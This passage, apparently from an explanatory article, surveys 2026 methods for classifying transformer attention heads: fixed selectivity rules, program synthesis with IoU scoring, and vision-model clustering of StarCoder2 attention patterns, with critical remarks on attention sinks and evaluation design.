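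How much remains unexplained depends on which properties the researcher thought to test. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this method can't find a feature that nobody was looking for.

### Classifying thousands of patterns

Anyone who studies heads one at a time soon faces a problem of numbers, since even GPT-2's smallest version has 144 of them. The simplest solution is a fixed set of rules. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) sorts heads into six classes by where they attend, such as the first token, the previous token or an earlier copy of the current one. It divides the attention on those target positions by a baseline:

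selectivity = attention to target positions / (1/(T − k))

T is the number of tokens and k is the number of target positions. A head is assigned to the class for which its selectivity is highest, if that selectivity is at least 30. With 101 tokens and one target, the baseline is 0.01, so a weight of 0.40 gives a selectivity of 40. With 21 tokens and one target, even a weight of 1 gives a selectivity of only 20, so no head could qualify. The paper also mentions previous-token selectivities of a million or more, which this formula can't produce in a prompt of ordinary length, so the actual calculation may use a different baseline.

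Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced fixed rules with short Python programs. They showed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of each head's strongest attention weights on simple stories and asked it for a program that would reproduce the pattern from the text alone. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models, then matched each head with the best program in the collection. Their measure of agreement is

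IoU = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

where A is the real pattern and Â the program's. It is 1 for identical patterns and 0 if they never overlap. The average was 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

Attention sinks make high scores easier to reach. A program that puts all attention on the first token scores 0.60/1.40, or 43%, on the "unhappiness" row, which has weights of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. The same program scores 0.96/1.04, or 92%, on the nearly inactive head, which puts 0.96 on the start token. Programs of this kind were the best match for a substantial share of GPT-2's heads. Hayes and colleagues suggest that scores rise with model size because heads become more specialised, but stronger sinks in the larger models could have the same effect.

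They therefore tested the programs by substituting them for heads in the models, starting with the best-matched heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% when they replaced only 5 to 10% of the heads, but that mainly shows that misdirected attention does harm. Switching the same heads off is a more demanding comparison. The programs did better than this in GPT-2 and the Llama model at every level tested. In TinyLlama they did no better until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced, probably because the first heads replaced were mostly sinks.

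In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated attention patterns as images instead of using descriptions. They trained a vision model on 72 million patterns from three StarCoder2 models completing Java code, then grouped similar patterns for each head. Some groups showed familiar diagonals and vertical lines, while others showed square blocks that the researchers hadn't seen described before and that didn't appear when the input was random tokens.

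A classifier given only the groups could predict whether a completion was correct in 55 to 70% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. Katzy and colleagues also switched off the heads that mattered most to the classifier. This produced a net gain of up to 271 correct answers out of 2,000 in the largest model on the task of predicting line endings. When they switched off too many heads, every correct answer became wrong.

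Katzy and colleagues chose the 2,000 cases so that the model was originally wrong in half of them. If a model is usually right in ordinary use, there are fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that could become wrong, so the gain could be much smaller. They say the method finds patterns without explaining them, and recommend it for choosing which heads to study in detail.
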